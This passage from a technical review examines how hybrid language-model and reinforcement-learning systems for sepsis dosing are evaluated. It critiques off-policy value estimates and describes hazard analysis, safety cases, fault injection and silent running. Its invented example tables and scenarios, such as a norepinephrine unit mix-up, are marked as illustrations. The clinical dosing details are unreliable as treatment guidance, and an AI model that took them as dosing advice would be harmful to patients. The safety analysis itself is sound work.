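| Best | 20% | 83.2% | 4.2 |
| Middle | 30% | 16.4% | 0.55 |
| Worst | 50% | 0.4% | 0.008 |

The action that the language model considered most likely has almost disappeared.

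Pei and colleagues also give a limit on the shift at each decision. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, which averages the logarithm of the ratio over the final policy's choices, cannot exceed $\ln 8-7/8$, or about 1.2, which corresponds to a typical ratio of about 3.3. Over 12 reviews the divergence could add up to 14.5, a typical ratio of nearly two million, so a policy that stays close to the language model at each decision can still be very far from it over a whole stay. The limit also does not apply to the distance from the clinicians' actual behaviour, which the language model only approximates.

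A second language model writes the rationale after the system has fixed the dose, so the rationale cannot change the recommendation. This model receives up to four recent sets of measurements but none of the critic's values. In one published example, R-LLMC recommends the highest fluid level although the patient has stable blood pressure and normal lactate and has already received a great deal of fluid. A fictional reviewer reduces the fluid to the lowest non-zero level. Pei and colleagues use the example to show that a clinician could notice the problem on the screen, but the recommendation itself also looks wrong.

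The rationale model was trained on explanations from another model that had access to the outcome of each patient's stay. Pei and colleagues removed the outcomes and rebuilt the explanations from earlier measurements, but they acknowledge that some hindsight may remain.

### R-LLMC's estimated gain

Pei and colleagues trained R-LLMC on 4,043 patients from MIMIC-III and tested it on 500 others, of whom 15.2% died. The reward is +1 for survival and −1 for death, discounted by the length of the stay, so every policy's true value must lie between −1 and 1.

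| Policy | DR estimate (95% CI) | FQE estimate | Effective sample, of 500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinicians, as modelled | 0.667 (0.644 to 0.691) | 0.567 | 500 |
| Random doses | −1.498 (−1.996 to 0.838) | 0.395 | 1.0 |
| Language model before fine-tuning | 0.181 (−0.281 to 1.013) | 0.308 | 2.1 |
| R-LLMC | 0.881 (0.762 to 0.968) | 0.685 | 1.9 |
| Small numerical network with R-LLMC's selection step | 0.880 (0.788 to 0.999) | 0.711 | 1.5 |
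| Critic choosing freely among all 25 actions | 0.931 (0.847 to 1.057) | 0.684 | 1.1 |

R-LLMC's DR estimate exceeds the clinicians' by 0.214 (95% CI 0.091 to 0.300), and its FQE estimate is also higher. Pei and colleagues say that these values are not changes in mortality. If they were, the gain would mean, ignoring the discount, about 11 fewer deaths per 100 patients in a group where 15 per 100 died. Better dosing of fluid and vasopressors is very unlikely to prevent 70% of deaths from sepsis.

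The estimate has weak support because the effective sample size is small. One patient carried two-thirds of the total weight at the end of the stay, and only three patients had more than ten times the average weight. The ratios also reached the cap, a factor of 20 in either direction, at 47% of steps. Removing the cap hardly changed the estimate (0.877), but the result still depends on a small number of patients.

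The confidence interval looks narrow for an effective sample of two because the DR estimate depends largely on the fitted value model. Of the 0.214 gain, 0.118 is the difference between the two FQE estimates, and the remaining 0.096 comes from the weighted corrections. The FQE models were fitted to the training patients' data and predict from the test patients' starting measurements, so the test patients' survival affects the result only through the corrections, whose weights are very uneven. The interval also treats the fitted models as fixed, so it leaves out the uncertainty from training them.

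Pei and colleagues consider agreement between DR and FQE more informative than either alone, but both use the same fitted predictions. The critic that selects the doses was also trained on the same patients. If a rare dose happened to precede several recoveries among those patients, the critic would score it highly and the FQE models would probably overestimate its value too.

The comparison with the small numerical network is more useful because it shows that the language model was not the source of the gain. With the same selection step, the network did about as well as the language model on one estimator and slightly better on the other. Pei and colleagues accept this and describe the language model's contribution as structural, in that the system can take clinical terms as input and still produce a policy that others can evaluate.

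They then tested the same language model, unchanged, at an intensive care unit at Peking University Third Hospital, with 571 patients and a mortality of 34%. They refitted the numerical parts there and evaluated only the vasopressor level. The gain over the clinicians shrank to 0.058 (95% CI −0.043 to 0.172), which is compatible with no benefit. On FQE, a conventional learned policy scored higher than R-LLMC (0.267 against 0.244).

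This second evaluation handled the weights better. Pei and colleagues mixed each policy with a model of the local clinicians until no ratio exceeded 20 and the effective sample in the validation data was at least 10% of the patients or ten patients, whichever was larger. The estimates therefore describe a mixture rather than R-LLMC itself. After the same mixing, random vasopressor doses had the same DR estimate as the clinicians (0.330). A real improvement would also be hard to detect with an evaluation that cannot distinguish random doses from expert care.

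### From a higher estimate to better care

Developers usually argue that a policy with a higher estimated value than the clinicians' would give patients better care. The argument needs all of the following premises:

- The estimate is accurate enough to show which policy is better.
- The records contain the reasons for past treatments that also affected outcomes.
- The processed data preserve the order of events.
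- The reward measures what matters to patients.
- Clinicians would carry out the recommendations as the evaluation assumes.

R-LLMC's effective sample size puts the accuracy of its estimate in doubt. The estimates for SepsisAgent, the language model that consults a patient simulator before prescribing, can also be checked, because Wu and colleagues report three for each policy from the same 725 episodes.

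| Policy | DR | WIS | Per-decision WIS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinicians | 5.06 | 5.27 | 10.82 |
| Gemini-3-Flash alone | 8.17 | 9.09 | 13.98 |
| Gemini-3-Flash with simulator | 4.05 | 10.01 | 11.33 |
| Gemini-3-Flash with simulator and guideline text | 4.49 | 7.78 | 12.24 |
| WD3QNE, a numerical policy | 8.72 | 12.07 | 23.20 |
| SepsisAgent | 10.01 | 11.14 | 23.40 |

Adding the simulator to Gemini-3-Flash halved its doubly robust (DR) estimate and raised its weighted importance sampling (WIS) estimate. The clinicians' scores suggest that the evaluation used the training reward of +15 for survival and −15 for death, since about two-thirds of the patients in the dataset survived, which would give a similar average of about 5.1. On that scale, ignoring the smaller rewards, the WIS estimate for Gemini with the simulator corresponds to about 83% survival, well above the rate under the clinicians,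 while the DR estimate corresponds to about 64%, slightly below it.

Another problem with the per-decision scores is that SepsisAgent's 23.40 is well above 15, the reward for survival. The published formula averages each step's reward over only the patients still in care. Suppose 100 patients all survive and earn 15 points each, half of them finishing at the first step and half at the second. The formula gives 7.5 for the first step and 15 for the second, a total of 22.5, although the true average is 15. This way of averaging probably explains why the clinicians score twice as high on this measure as on the other two.

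The published DR formula may also contain a mistake, possibly only in notation. It uses the cumulative ratio inside a recursion that already accumulates ratios, so early ratios would be counted many times. Wu and colleagues report no confidence intervals or effective sample sizes, and they do not explain how they obtained probabilities for language models that state a single choice. SepsisAgent leads on two of the three measures, but without that information readers cannot tell whether its lead over WD3QNE is due to chance.

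Rankings also change between datasets. The AI Clinician has a lower DR estimate than WD3QNE on MIMIC-IV (5.98 against 8.72) but a higher one on MIMIC-III (9.91 against 6.40). *Position* (2024), a critique of reinforcement learning for treatment decisions, reports more than 17,000 evaluation experiments on a public sepsis dataset, in which results also varied significantly with the evaluation measure and with how researchers defined states, actions and rewards. In some cases random policies beat the learned ones.

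### Treatment withdrawn at the end of life

Doctors sometimes stop vasopressors because the patient is dying and the family has chosen comfort care. The structured records show a very sick patient and a falling dose, but often not the reason. A policy that imitates those records may learn to reduce treatment as patients deteriorate. *Unmasking Toxic Mimicry in Medical Offline Reinforcement Learning for ICU Sepsis Management* (Ren and Liao, 2026) calls this toxic mimicry and proposes an audit to detect it.

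One study compared two sepsis policies, MedDT and HCT-RL, neither of which includes a language model. MedDT imitates clinicians and receives the patient's earlier treatments as input, while HCT-RL learns partly from estimated values and does not receive those treatments. MedDT was better by the usual measures. It predicted the clinicians' doses far more closely and had a slightly higher FQE estimate (65.29 against 63.43).

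Ren and Liao then changed only the lactate value in each test patient's record, raising it through 15 levels. HCT-RL increased treatment steadily, by about 10% in total. MedDT reduced treatment by about 15% at moderate to high lactate, then partly restored it at the extremes. In another audit, they lowered blood pressure, either alone or while also raising heart rate and lactate. HCT-RL raised the vasopressor dose more steeply when all three worsened than when blood pressure fell alone. MedDT responded almost identically in both cases, and on MIMIC-IV it gave less vasopressor to the sicker patients.

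Any clinician can recognize this kind of change in response to lactate as a warning, but the value estimates did not reflect it. A policy that copies clinicians closely will have a value close to theirs, even if it also copies a harmful practice in a minority of cases.

The cause is less certain than the behaviour. The data had no labels for comfort care, and Ren and Liao did not retrain MedDT without the patients from whom doctors had withdrawn treatment. HCT-RL differs from MedDT in several ways, so the comparison cannot show which difference mattered. In the lactate audit, Ren and Liao measure fluid and vasopressors together, although their abstract describes a fall in vasopressor dose. A third audit counts any response to random changes in creatinine as a fault, but creatinine reflects kidney function, which is a legitimate reason to change fluids.

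Ren and Liao acknowledge that passing the audit would not show that a policy helps patients. But the audit needs few resources and no importance weights, and testers could apply it to a hybrid by changing the lactate value in both the numerical record and the text. A language model that reads notes might reduce the underlying problem, because notes often record a decision to move to comfort care. R-LLMC does not use notes to generate its proposals, so it cannot benefit in this way.

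Other missing reasons are harder to audit. *Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Observational Health Settings* points out that a policy limited to fluids and vasopressors leaves out other treatments that patients may receive. If patients on one dose also tended to receive antibiotics sooner, the estimate could attribute the antibiotics' effect to the dose.

### Events in the wrong order

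Hospital staff measure and treat patients at irregular times, but most studies sort the data into equal intervals before training. Of the 50 studies that Frost and colleagues reviewed, 43 used equal intervals. The AI Clinician, R-LLMC and SepsisAgent all use four-hour intervals.

Suppose a nurse measures high glucose at 10:06 and raises the insulin rate at 10:20. If the interval runs from 08:00 to 12:00, a common method pairs the new insulin rate with measurements from before 08:00, when glucose was normal. The high reading then appears in the next state, as if the extra insulin had caused it.

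Frost and colleagues looked for this reversal in 12,238 intensive care patients on insulin infusions in MIMIC-IV. Staff typically raised insulin 14 minutes after a high glucose reading and lowered it 8 minutes after a low one. Even with one-hour intervals, more than 70% of these pairs of readings and dose changes fell within a single interval and so appeared in the wrong order. The share grew with longer intervals. Averaging also hid many episodes of high and low glucose.

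To measure the consequences, Frost and colleagues ran a simulated trial with 30 virtual patients with type 1 diabetes, using 18 for training, 6 for validation and 6 for testing. A competent but imperfect policy stood in for the clinician and made decisions at random intervals of 10 minutes to two hours. They trained three algorithms on its records, either with the original timing or after resampling, and ran each combination 50 times. They then tested the trained policies on the virtual test patients to compare their true value with the FQE estimate.

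With the original timing, the two value-based algorithms clearly outperformed the simulated clinician, and FQE predicted their results fairly well. With four-hour intervals, every algorithm did worse than the simulated clinician, and up to 60% worse than with the original timing. But FQE on the resampled data predicted returns 1.5 to 3 times better than the policies achieved. The evaluation repeated the policies' error because both had learned from the same distorted records.

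The size of this effect may not carry over to sepsis. Glucose can change quickly, and the simulated clinician's timing was random, whereas real staff act sooner when a patient deteriorates. The trial also tested only FQE, not importance weighting. But vasopressors act within minutes, so a four-hour interval could easily reverse cause and effect in sepsis data too. A hybrid that reads notes adds another timing problem, because a nurse may write at 14:00 about something that happened at 11:00. If the evaluation uses the time of the event, the policy at noon receives information that was not written down until 14:00.

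### Rewards, and what clinicians do with the advice

Even a perfect estimate would measure only the reward. R-LLMC's reward is survival, so two policies have the same value if the same number of patients survive stays of the same length, even if one policy leaves more survivors with damaged kidneys. R-LLMC's recommendation of the maximum fluid dose for a stable patient might therefore not lower its value. Adding rewards for organ function would account for such harm, but developers would then have to decide how to weigh kidney damage against death.

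The estimates also assume that the patient receives whatever the policy chooses. In the simulation by Festor and colleagues, physicians refused many recommendations, including safe ones. Clinicians will probably refuse most often when a recommendation differs sharply from usual practice. Only recommendations that differ from usual care can contribute to an estimated gain over it, so the share of the gain lost could be larger than the share of recommendations refused.

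The calculation also leaves out the rationale. R-LLMC's estimate would be the same with a persuasive rationale, a confusing one or none, even though the rationale could affect which recommendations clinicians follow. To include this effect, an evaluation would need data on how clinicians respond to the advice in the form they would see it.

*Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* combined an estimate from past records with an experiment on physicians. For the estimate, the researchers used weighted importance sampling to compare their model with clinicians on 6,928 patients from MIMIC-IV, and they repeated the comparison in subgroups of complex cases. This took for granted how physicians would use the model's advice. The experiment tested their use of it on paper cases, where the advice made no significant difference to the quality of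 their decisions.

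## Hazard analysis and deliberate fault testing of the whole system

Off-policy evaluation uses records that researchers have already cleaned and converted to common units. At the bedside, a hybrid system must clean and convert the data itself, and a mismatch between its components can produce a dangerous dose even if the policy's estimated value is high.

Developers often test the language model and the policy separately. Two validated components make a validated system only if each also satisfies every assumption about it that is built into the other. Separate tests cannot establish this, because developers give each component the input they expect it to receive.

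### Two correct components and a wrong dose

Suppose a hospital charts norepinephrine in µg/kg per hour. A language model copies the current dose from the nursing note into a field called "norepinephrine dose", and its specification requires the number to match the note. The policy interprets the same field as µg/kg per minute, the unit in its training records.

A patient with a mean arterial pressure of 63 mmHg is receiving a vasopressor at 1.2 µg/kg per hour, which equals 0.02 µg/kg per minute. The language model correctly writes 1.2, but the policy processes the number as 1.2 µg/kg per minute, a dose for extreme shock, and recommends the highest vasopressor level. That would be reasonable for a patient whose pressure was still low on such a dose, but in the AI Clinician's grid the highest level starts above 0.45 µg/kg per minute, more than 22 times what this patient is receiving.

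Testers might have compared the language model's output with 1,000 notes and found 990 exact matches, and evaluated the policy on thousands of patients with correctly converted doses. Even if both tests were done carefully and honestly, the combined system would still misjudge every patient on norepinephrine. Running the two components together on a few real notes would expose the problem, and passing the unit along with the number would fix most of it.

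*VITAL* (2026), a framework for validating AI agents in drug development, highlights the point where an agent's decision becomes a software action. One wrong parameter there can turn a sensible intention into a harmful action. *AI Morbidity and Mortality* (2026), which proposes a way to review failures of clinical AI, includes two similar cases. In one, the AI accepted a pill bottle's instruction to take methotrexate daily, although confusing daily and weekly doses of this drug is a well-known and dangerous mistake. In the other, the AI left out a child's weight when converting an antibiotic recommendation into a dose.

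### Test results depend on the conditions of use

Even a sound component test may not apply once the component is part of a larger system. In *Safety and accuracy diverge across deployment conditions in clinical large language models*, Wind, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) used a method they call SaFE-Scale to test 34 models on 200 written radiology questions under six conditions. A high-risk error is a wrong answer that could plausibly lead to meaningful harm, delay or mismanagement. Dangerous overconfidence means consistently giving a risky wrong answer when asked the same question repeatedly.

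| What the models received | Accuracy | High-risk errors | Dangerous overconfidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| The question alone | 73.5% | 12.0% | 8.0% |
| Evidence written by clinicians | 94.1% | 2.6% | 1.6% |
| The same evidence plus one distracting sentence | 92.5% | 3.5% | 2.3% |
| Text from a single search | 76.0% | 9.6% | 5.7% |
| A report from a multi-step search | 78.1% | 10.3% | 8.0% |
| As much retrieved text as the model could take | 74.0% | 10.6% | 6.0% |

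The condition explained 45% of the variation in high-risk errors, and the model family, such as Qwen or Llama, explained 8%. The gap was similar for accuracy (43% and 9%) and smaller for dangerous overconfidence (38% and 17%).

These shares probably overstate how much a hospital could gain by changing the conditions. The clinicians knew the correct answers when they wrote their evidence, which no hospital could do for a new patient. Among the four conditions without that evidence, high-risk errors ranged only from 9.6% to 12.0%. Model family also does not capture differences within a family, such as model size, which are part of the 43% of variation that neither factor explained. The choice of model may therefore matter about as much as the conditions.

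The comparison between the two kinds of search is more useful for hybrids. Switching from a single search to a multi-step one raised accuracy by 2 percentage points but also raised dangerous overconfidence from 5.7% to 8.0%. A developer who measured only accuracy would count the switch as an improvement. If the rest of the system used the model's consistency to decide when to call a clinician, it would miss more of the risky errors.

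### An error log from six connected agents

*Complete escape register catalog* (Siegel, 2026) is the error log of PharmMesh, a system in which six language-model agents prepare medication advice for a pharmacist. It supplements Siegel's preprint on the system and has 31 entries from February and March 2026. All the patients are synthetic, and the system has no learned treatment policy, so it is not a hybrid. But many of the failures arose between agents, and a hybrid could fail in the same ways.

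| What happened | Why separate tests could miss it |
|---|---|
| The reviewing agent received "Social History: N/A" while the reasoning agent had the actual history | Each agent could handle its own input correctly; the code that prepared the reviewer's summary dropped a category |
| A patient's age came out as 85 in one run and 86 in another | A function that computed the age correctly existed, but nobody had connected it to the agents |
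| The reasoning agent omitted one of ten drugs, and the resulting revisions passed through four more agents | Each later agent was responding to what it had received |
| The reasoning improved, the reviewer stopped objecting, and a high-risk patient received the lowest urgency rating | Both agents were working well, but the warning had depended on their disagreement |

A better language model can make the whole system less safe if another part relied on the old model's weaknesses, so developers need to repeat the whole-system test after upgrading any component.

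In another entry, the reviewer agreed with the plan for a patient with digoxin poisoning in 6 of 16 runs. Siegel responded with fixed checks. Of 29 such checks, 11 read the patient's record directly, so an agent's mistake cannot make them wrong, though a mistake in the record still could.

Siegel also runs the agents on models from different companies to prevent shared errors. This may make shared errors rarer but will not eliminate them. When Wind and colleagues combined models from Qwen, Google and Mistral, all three chose the same wrong answer on 4.5% of questions asked without evidence.

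The log cannot be used to estimate failure rates for other systems. Its developer recorded failures as they appeared, mostly in repeated runs of four test cases, and generally closed an entry once a fix worked on those cases.

### Listing failures one at a time

Hazard analysis looks for such problems before they occur. Device makers, who are legally required to manage risk, can choose among several methods. *From Safety Documentation to Safety Knowledge Support* (2026) matches three to different purposes: failure mode and effects analysis for component failures, systems-theoretic process analysis for unsafe interactions and control, and assurance cases for structured argument.

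In failure mode, effects and criticality analysis (FMECA), a team lists each part of a system, the ways it can fail and the effects of each failure, then rates how often the failure occurs, how severe it is and how hard it is to detect. A part can be a single message. *Toward a Human-Centered Uml for Risk Analysis* applied the method to a command that sets the air pressure in a medical robot's artificial muscles. If the command goes missing, the robot stays still and the patient has to wait. If the output spikes, the robot may move uncontrollably and injure someone.

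Here is an invented entry for the sepsis hybrid, with ratings from 1 (best) to 5 (worst).

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Item | Current norepinephrine dose, passed from the language model to the policy |
| Failure mode | Hourly dose treated as a dose per minute |
| Effect on the policy | The patient appears to need an extreme dose |
| Effect on the patient | Possible overdose, with dangerously high blood pressure |
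| Ratings | Occurrence 2, severity 5, difficulty of detection 3 |
| Priority | 2 × 5 × 3 = 30, out of a maximum of 125 |
| Action | Pass the unit with the number, and reject numbers without a unit |

Multiplying the ratings gives a convenient but sometimes misleading ranking. A rare, fatal error that staff would probably notice might score 1 × 5 × 2 = 10, while a frequent nuisance scores 4 × 2 × 2 = 16. Teams should therefore review every failure with the highest severity, whatever its score.

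*Evaluating Patient Safety Risks in Generative AI* (Bednarczyk, Zaghir and colleagues, 2026) adapted FMECA to clinical summaries written by language models. A panel of eight experts identified 14 failure modes from the literature and their own discussions, and defined five-point scales for the three ratings. Reviewers independently annotated 36 discharge summaries that GPT-OSS-120B had written from the records of four patients at Geneva University Hospitals.

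The reviewers' usability rating averaged 79.2 out of 100. Their agreement improved between the two rounds, and by the end it was moderate to substantial on which failures were present and good on severity and detectability. This suggests that different people can apply the framework fairly consistently. But with only four patients, the reviewers may have agreed more in the later round partly because they had come to know the cases. Their agreement also does not show that their severity ratings predict harm.

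A hybrid system would need new ratings because the summary goes to a policy as well as a clinician. A doctor might notice an odd sentence about heart failure and check the chart, but a policy would compute a dose from it. The severity of the error depends on how much it changes the dose (the interface's gain).

### Unsafe treatment when nothing has failed

FMECA starts from a part that fails, so it can miss accidents in which every part works. Systems-theoretic process analysis (STPA) instead examines how the treatment is controlled. Analysts first name the harms to prevent, then diagram who or what controls the treatment and what information comes back to them. For each control action, they consider four ways it could be unsafe. The table applies this to the hybrid's advice to raise norepinephrine.

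| How the action could be unsafe | Example |
|---|---|
| Missing when the patient needs it | Blood pressure falls at 12:30, but the next review is at 16:00 |
| Given when it causes harm | The system advises an increase that the nurse has already made |
| Too early, too late or in the wrong order | A doctor carries out the noon advice at 14:00, after the pressure has recovered |
| Continued too long or stopped too soon | The dose stays high because nothing prompts staff to lower it |

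The analysts then work out how each case could arise, including the one in which the nurse has already made the increase. In that case, the nurse raises norepinephrine from 0.10 to 0.20 µg/kg/min at 11:50 but does not chart the change until 12:15. At noon the record still shows 0.10, so the policy chooses 0.20 and the language model writes "increase by 0.10". The doctor follows this advice and raises the dose from 0.20 to 0.30.

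The record was only slightly late, the policy chose the dose that the nurse had chosen, and the language model's sentence was accurate for the record it received. The danger came from expressing the advice as a change. The system must therefore state the full dose and the current rate it assumed, and should take that rate directly from the pump.

STPA produces no probabilities, and its results depend on how completely the analysts describe the ward. If their diagram leaves out the nurse, they will not find this accident.

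### Arguing that the system is safe enough

A *safety case* is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use in a particular setting. In a University of York doctoral thesis, *Safety Assurance for Patient-Facing Clinical Conversational Agents (CAs)*, Aftab (2025) builds safety cases for several conversational systems, including one that calculates insulin doses for women with gestational diabetes and another in use in NHS hospitals. Aftab derives separate safety requirements for the whole system, the machine learning model and its data, then links each requirement to a hazard.

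The main hazards in the insulin system are a wrong dose and no dose. A safety case needs evidence on both, because blocking more doubtful doses leaves more patients without a dose.

An invented entry for the sepsis hybrid might read:

- **Claim:** Unit errors in the norepinephrine field lead to an unsafe dose in fewer than 1 in 100,000 recommendations.
- **Context:** Adult intensive care in one hospital, with a doctor approving each dose.
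- **Argument:** Unit errors are rare, and the checks stop nearly all the unsafe doses they cause.
- **Evidence needed:** An audit of how often unit errors occur, and a test that counts how many get past the checks.
- **Assumption:** The hospital does not change how it charts infusions.

Writing out the argument for safety lets a reviewer challenge each step. For example, an audit that assumes the charting software will stay the same no longer applies if the hospital installs new software. The main weakness is that the people who write a safety case usually want the system approved, so they may look harder for supporting evidence than for counterexamples. Aftab's interviews with stakeholders suggest that the method helps teams find failures that depend on context, but they do not show that it makes patients safer.

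### The AI Clinician's four hazards

In the best-known application of these ideas to a learned sepsis policy, *Assuring the safety of AI-based clinical decision support systems*, Festor, Jia and colleagues (2022) examined the AI Clinician, which does not include a language model. They used AMLAS (Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems), a method that traces hazards in the whole system to requirements for its machine learning parts. They defined four dangerous choices from expert opinion and the literature, and used past records to count how often clinicians had made them.

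| Dangerous choice | Patient's condition | Times the condition occurred | Clinicians made the choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| No vasopressor and little or no fluid | Mean arterial pressure below 55 mmHg | 29,089 | 53.7% |
| Maximum vasopressor | Mean arterial pressure above 95 mmHg | 118,869 | 2.5% |
| No fluid | Low arterial and central venous pressure | 661 | 53.8% |
| Maximum fluid | Normal arterial pressure, high central venous pressure and over 10 litres of accumulated fluid | 9,409 | 37.4% |

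They then retrained the policy with a penalty of 30 points for each dangerous choice, a figure they reached by trial and error. Across 984,269 decision points, clinicians had made 21,489 dangerous choices. The original AI Clinician would have made 20,079 and the retrained version 18,929, or 12% fewer than the clinicians. (The clinicians' counts for the four hazards add up to 22,489. Some decisions may fall under two hazards, but a difference of exactly 1,000 could also be a slip.)

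The retrained policy is an improvement, but it still makes 18,929 dangerous choices, even though the researchers had precisely defined all four kinds. The penalty lowers the reward for such choices but doesn't rule them out. Survival is worth 200 points more than death, so, ignoring discounting, the policy will still make a dangerous choice if it estimates that doing so raises the chance of survival by more than 15 percentage points. A fixed rule could have blocked all four kinds, but it would also have blocked the few choices that were justified.

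Some of the doctors' decisions were probably justified. Festor and colleagues note that doctors may deliberately raise blood pressure after certain brain haemorrhages, and that the data still included some dying patients in whom doctors had chosen not to treat low blood pressure. Clinicians also tended to leave low blood pressure untreated in patients who were otherwise relatively well.

The study also reports that the policy's estimated value fell only from 99.5 to 90, compared with 0 for clinicians. On a scale where survival scores 100 and death scores -100, a value of 99.5 would mean that almost every patient survived. This is not believable, so the estimates are little help in judging whether the penalty made treatment less effective.

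In a hybrid system, testers would have to check the four hazards against the patient's true condition. If the language model reports a blood pressure of 50 as 75, withholding treatment no longer counts as dangerous in the policy's data. Festor and colleagues also list hazards they had not yet covered, including giving fluid to patients with heart failure. Notes often record heart failure, so a language model could help prevent this hazard, or cause it by missing the diagnosis.

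### Injecting faults on purpose

Hazard analysis yields a list of possible failures but does not measure how often the system stops them. Fault injection can. A test of a sepsis hybrid could follow these steps:

1. Choose an interface, such as the list of facts that the language model passes to the policy.
2. Collect cases in which clinicians have confirmed the correct values, and define in advance what counts as an unsafe dose for each patient.
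3. Run each case several times without changes, to measure how much the dose varies by itself.
4. Insert one fault and run the case again. The fault can be an omission, a wrong unit, a stale value or a contradiction between two sources.
5. Record the change in dose, whether the new dose is unsafe, and which check stops it.
6. Repeat the test with the fault in the original note, since the language model may correct it or make it worse.
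7. Continue some runs over several reviews in a patient simulator, because a wrong dose changes the patient's later condition.

Step 7 matters because feedback can enlarge an error. *Cascade Amplification in Administrative AI Pipelines* studied five linked administrative tools in primary care, with a loop between referral and scheduling. The study's measure of amplification reached 2.2, above its preset threshold of 1.2 for clinical relevance. A sepsis hybrid also has a feedback loop, which runs through the patient.

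Injected faults should resemble real ones. *Evaluating AI Generated Summaries for Cancer Patients* (2026) found that most failures were subtle distortions or over-interpretations rather than outright inventions. A realistic test would therefore change "possible early heart failure" to "no significant heart disease" more often than it would invent a heart attack. Testers should also include cases known to be hard, because a small random sample could miss them. In the study by Wind and colleagues, the 15 riskiest questions had high-risk error rates of 53% to 97% when models received no evidence.

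Testers can insert a fault into every case to collect data quickly, then weight the results by how often each fault occurs in practice. If fault $k$ occurs in a share $f_k$ of recommendations, and a share $q_k$ of those faults ends in an unsafe dose that passes every check, the faults add

$$\sum_k f_k\,q_k$$

to the residual risk, assuming that faults rarely occur together.

Published error rates give a starting point for $f_k$. *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs* (Asgari, Montaña-Brown and colleagues, 2025) presents a way to classify errors in medical summaries. According to TORTUS, whose note-writing software uses the framework, tests on 450 simulated NHS consultations found that 1.5% of note content was invented and 3.5% of transcript content was missing. These are shares of text from consultations, so a hospital would still need to measure how often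 its own system loses a fact that affects the dose.

### Reading the results of a fault test

The numbers in the next two tables are invented. Testers insert each fault into 1,000 cases. Fixed rules check every dose, and clinicians review the doses the rules allow.

| Fault | Dose changed | Unsafe dose | Stopped by rules | Stopped by clinicians | Got through |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart failure omitted | 180 | 90 | 9 | 36 | 45 |
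| Hourly dose read as per minute | 700 | 600 | 540 | 45 | 15 |
| Yesterday's lactate used | 250 | 80 | 40 | 10 | 30 |
| Note and monitor disagree on blood pressure | 120 | 40 | 4 | 24 | 12 |

Together, the checks stop 708 of 810 unsafe doses, or 87%. That average mostly reflects the unit errors, which are easy to stop. When the language model omits heart failure, half of the unsafe doses get through, because the rules have no information about the missing diagnosis. *Agentic AI in medicine* (2026) recommends reporting how often and under what conditions harmful behaviour occurs, how severe it is and how well safeguards work, instead of a single overall score.

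The picture changes again when testers account for how common each fault is.

| Fault | Occurrences per 10,000 recommendations | Unsafe doses that get through, per 10,000 recommendations |
|---|---|---|
| Heart failure omitted | 350 | 15.75 |
| Hourly dose read as per minute | 10 | 0.15 |
| Yesterday's lactate used | 500 | 15.00 |
| Note and monitor disagree on blood pressure | 100 | 1.20 |
| **Total** | | **32.10** |

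Unit errors caused nearly three-quarters of the unsafe doses in the test but account for less than 1% of the added risk. Omissions and stale values account for 96%, so the developers should work on those first. They could show the clinician the original note beside the summary, or have the system reject any lactate value without a recent timestamp.

The safety case claimed that unit errors lead to an unsafe dose in fewer than 1 in 100,000 recommendations, but the test gives an estimate of 1.5 in 100,000. With only 15 failures, the true rate could be just below the limit, but the evidence does not support the claim. Even if no unsafe doses had got through in 1,000 cases, the true share could still have been as high as about 0.3%.

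The clinicians' column is the hardest to measure. Clinicians would have to review the 217 unsafe doses that passed the rules, mixed with safe doses so that the reviewers do not expect errors. If one recommendation in 50 were unsafe, they would have to complete 10,850 reviews. Physicians in the sepsis simulation at Imperial College London took 5.4 minutes per patient, and at that rate the reviews would take nearly 1,000 hours. A shorter test with more frequent errors is practical, but it will probably overestimate how many errors clinicians catch in ordinary work.

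Fault injection also covers only the faults that someone has thought of. In one entry in Siegel's log, software recorded an agreement as a disagreement because the reviewer's explanation contained the word "dissent". Few testers would have thought to inject that fault. Error logs and reviews of real incidents can supply such cases for later tests.

Nobody appears to have published a fault injection test on a hybrid clinical system that follows a fault from the language model or the policy, through the checks, to the final dose. The closest studies each cover part of that path. *MedToolFault and MedGuard* put faults into agents' record-keeping tools, but those agents had no separate treatment policy. Ren and Liao altered lactate values and measured the change in dose, but their policies had no language model. Wind and colleagues added a distracting sentence to good evidence, which raised high-risk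 errors by about a third while accuracy fell by less than 2 percentage points. Their test used exam-style questions and did not involve dosing or clinician review.

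## Silent running and trials with patients

Fault injection tests a hybrid system on prepared cases. On a ward, notes arrive unfinished, laboratories correct results they have already reported, and patients' conditions change while the software is still running. Developers can expose a system to these conditions in three stages.

| Stage | What it can show for the first time | What it leaves unknown |
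|---|---|---|
| Silent running, with live data and hidden output | Whether the system copes with live records, and which doses it would recommend | How clinicians would respond, and how its doses would affect patients |
| Small supervised use, with a clinician approving each dose | How clinicians use the advice, and how patients fare over several decisions | Whether patients do better than they otherwise would, and how often rare harms occur |
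| Randomised trial | Whether the system changes outcomes, compared with usual care | Very rare harms, and results in other hospitals or with later versions |

### What silent running can test

A live system has only the data that exist when it makes a decision, but tests on past records sometimes include later data. Emory University's *Time for an AI checkup* (2026) reports that Shengpu Tang and colleagues found a slight time misalignment in most papers on reinforcement learning for sepsis treatment from the past decade, including their own. The software sometimes used a later event to predict an earlier one. As with the resampled insulin data, tests on records with the same fault cannot reveal it. In simulations, the flawed policies recommended too much or too little treatment in nearly half of patient states.

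Silent running can show whether a policy relies on information that isn't yet available when it makes a recommendation. Developers store each live recommendation, then rerun the policy for the same patients a week later on the completed records, prepared in the same way as the training data. If a dose recommended at noon changes in the rerun, the policy was relying on information that nobody had at noon.

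Silent running tests a prediction more fully than a treatment policy. If a hidden alert predicts sepsis, researchers can check whether the patient develops it. But if a policy's hidden recommendation is norepinephrine and the doctor gives fluid, researchers cannot observe how the patient would have responded to norepinephrine.

In silent running, the doctor chooses the treatment, and the next recommendation is for a patient whose condition reflects that choice. As in past records, few patients would happen to receive the recommended treatment at every review, so silent running shows very little about the effects of following the policy for a full day. It also does not show which recommendations clinicians would refuse, or how much the advice would change the doses they choose, as it did in the simulated intensive care study.

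### COMPOSER-LLM in two emergency departments

*Development and prospective implementation of a large language model based system* (Shashikumar, Mohammadi and colleagues, 2025) describes silent running of COMPOSER-LLM at two hospitals in San Diego. COMPOSER-LLM combines notes with measurements in real time, but it is not a hybrid because it joins a language model to a sepsis predictor rather than to a treatment policy.

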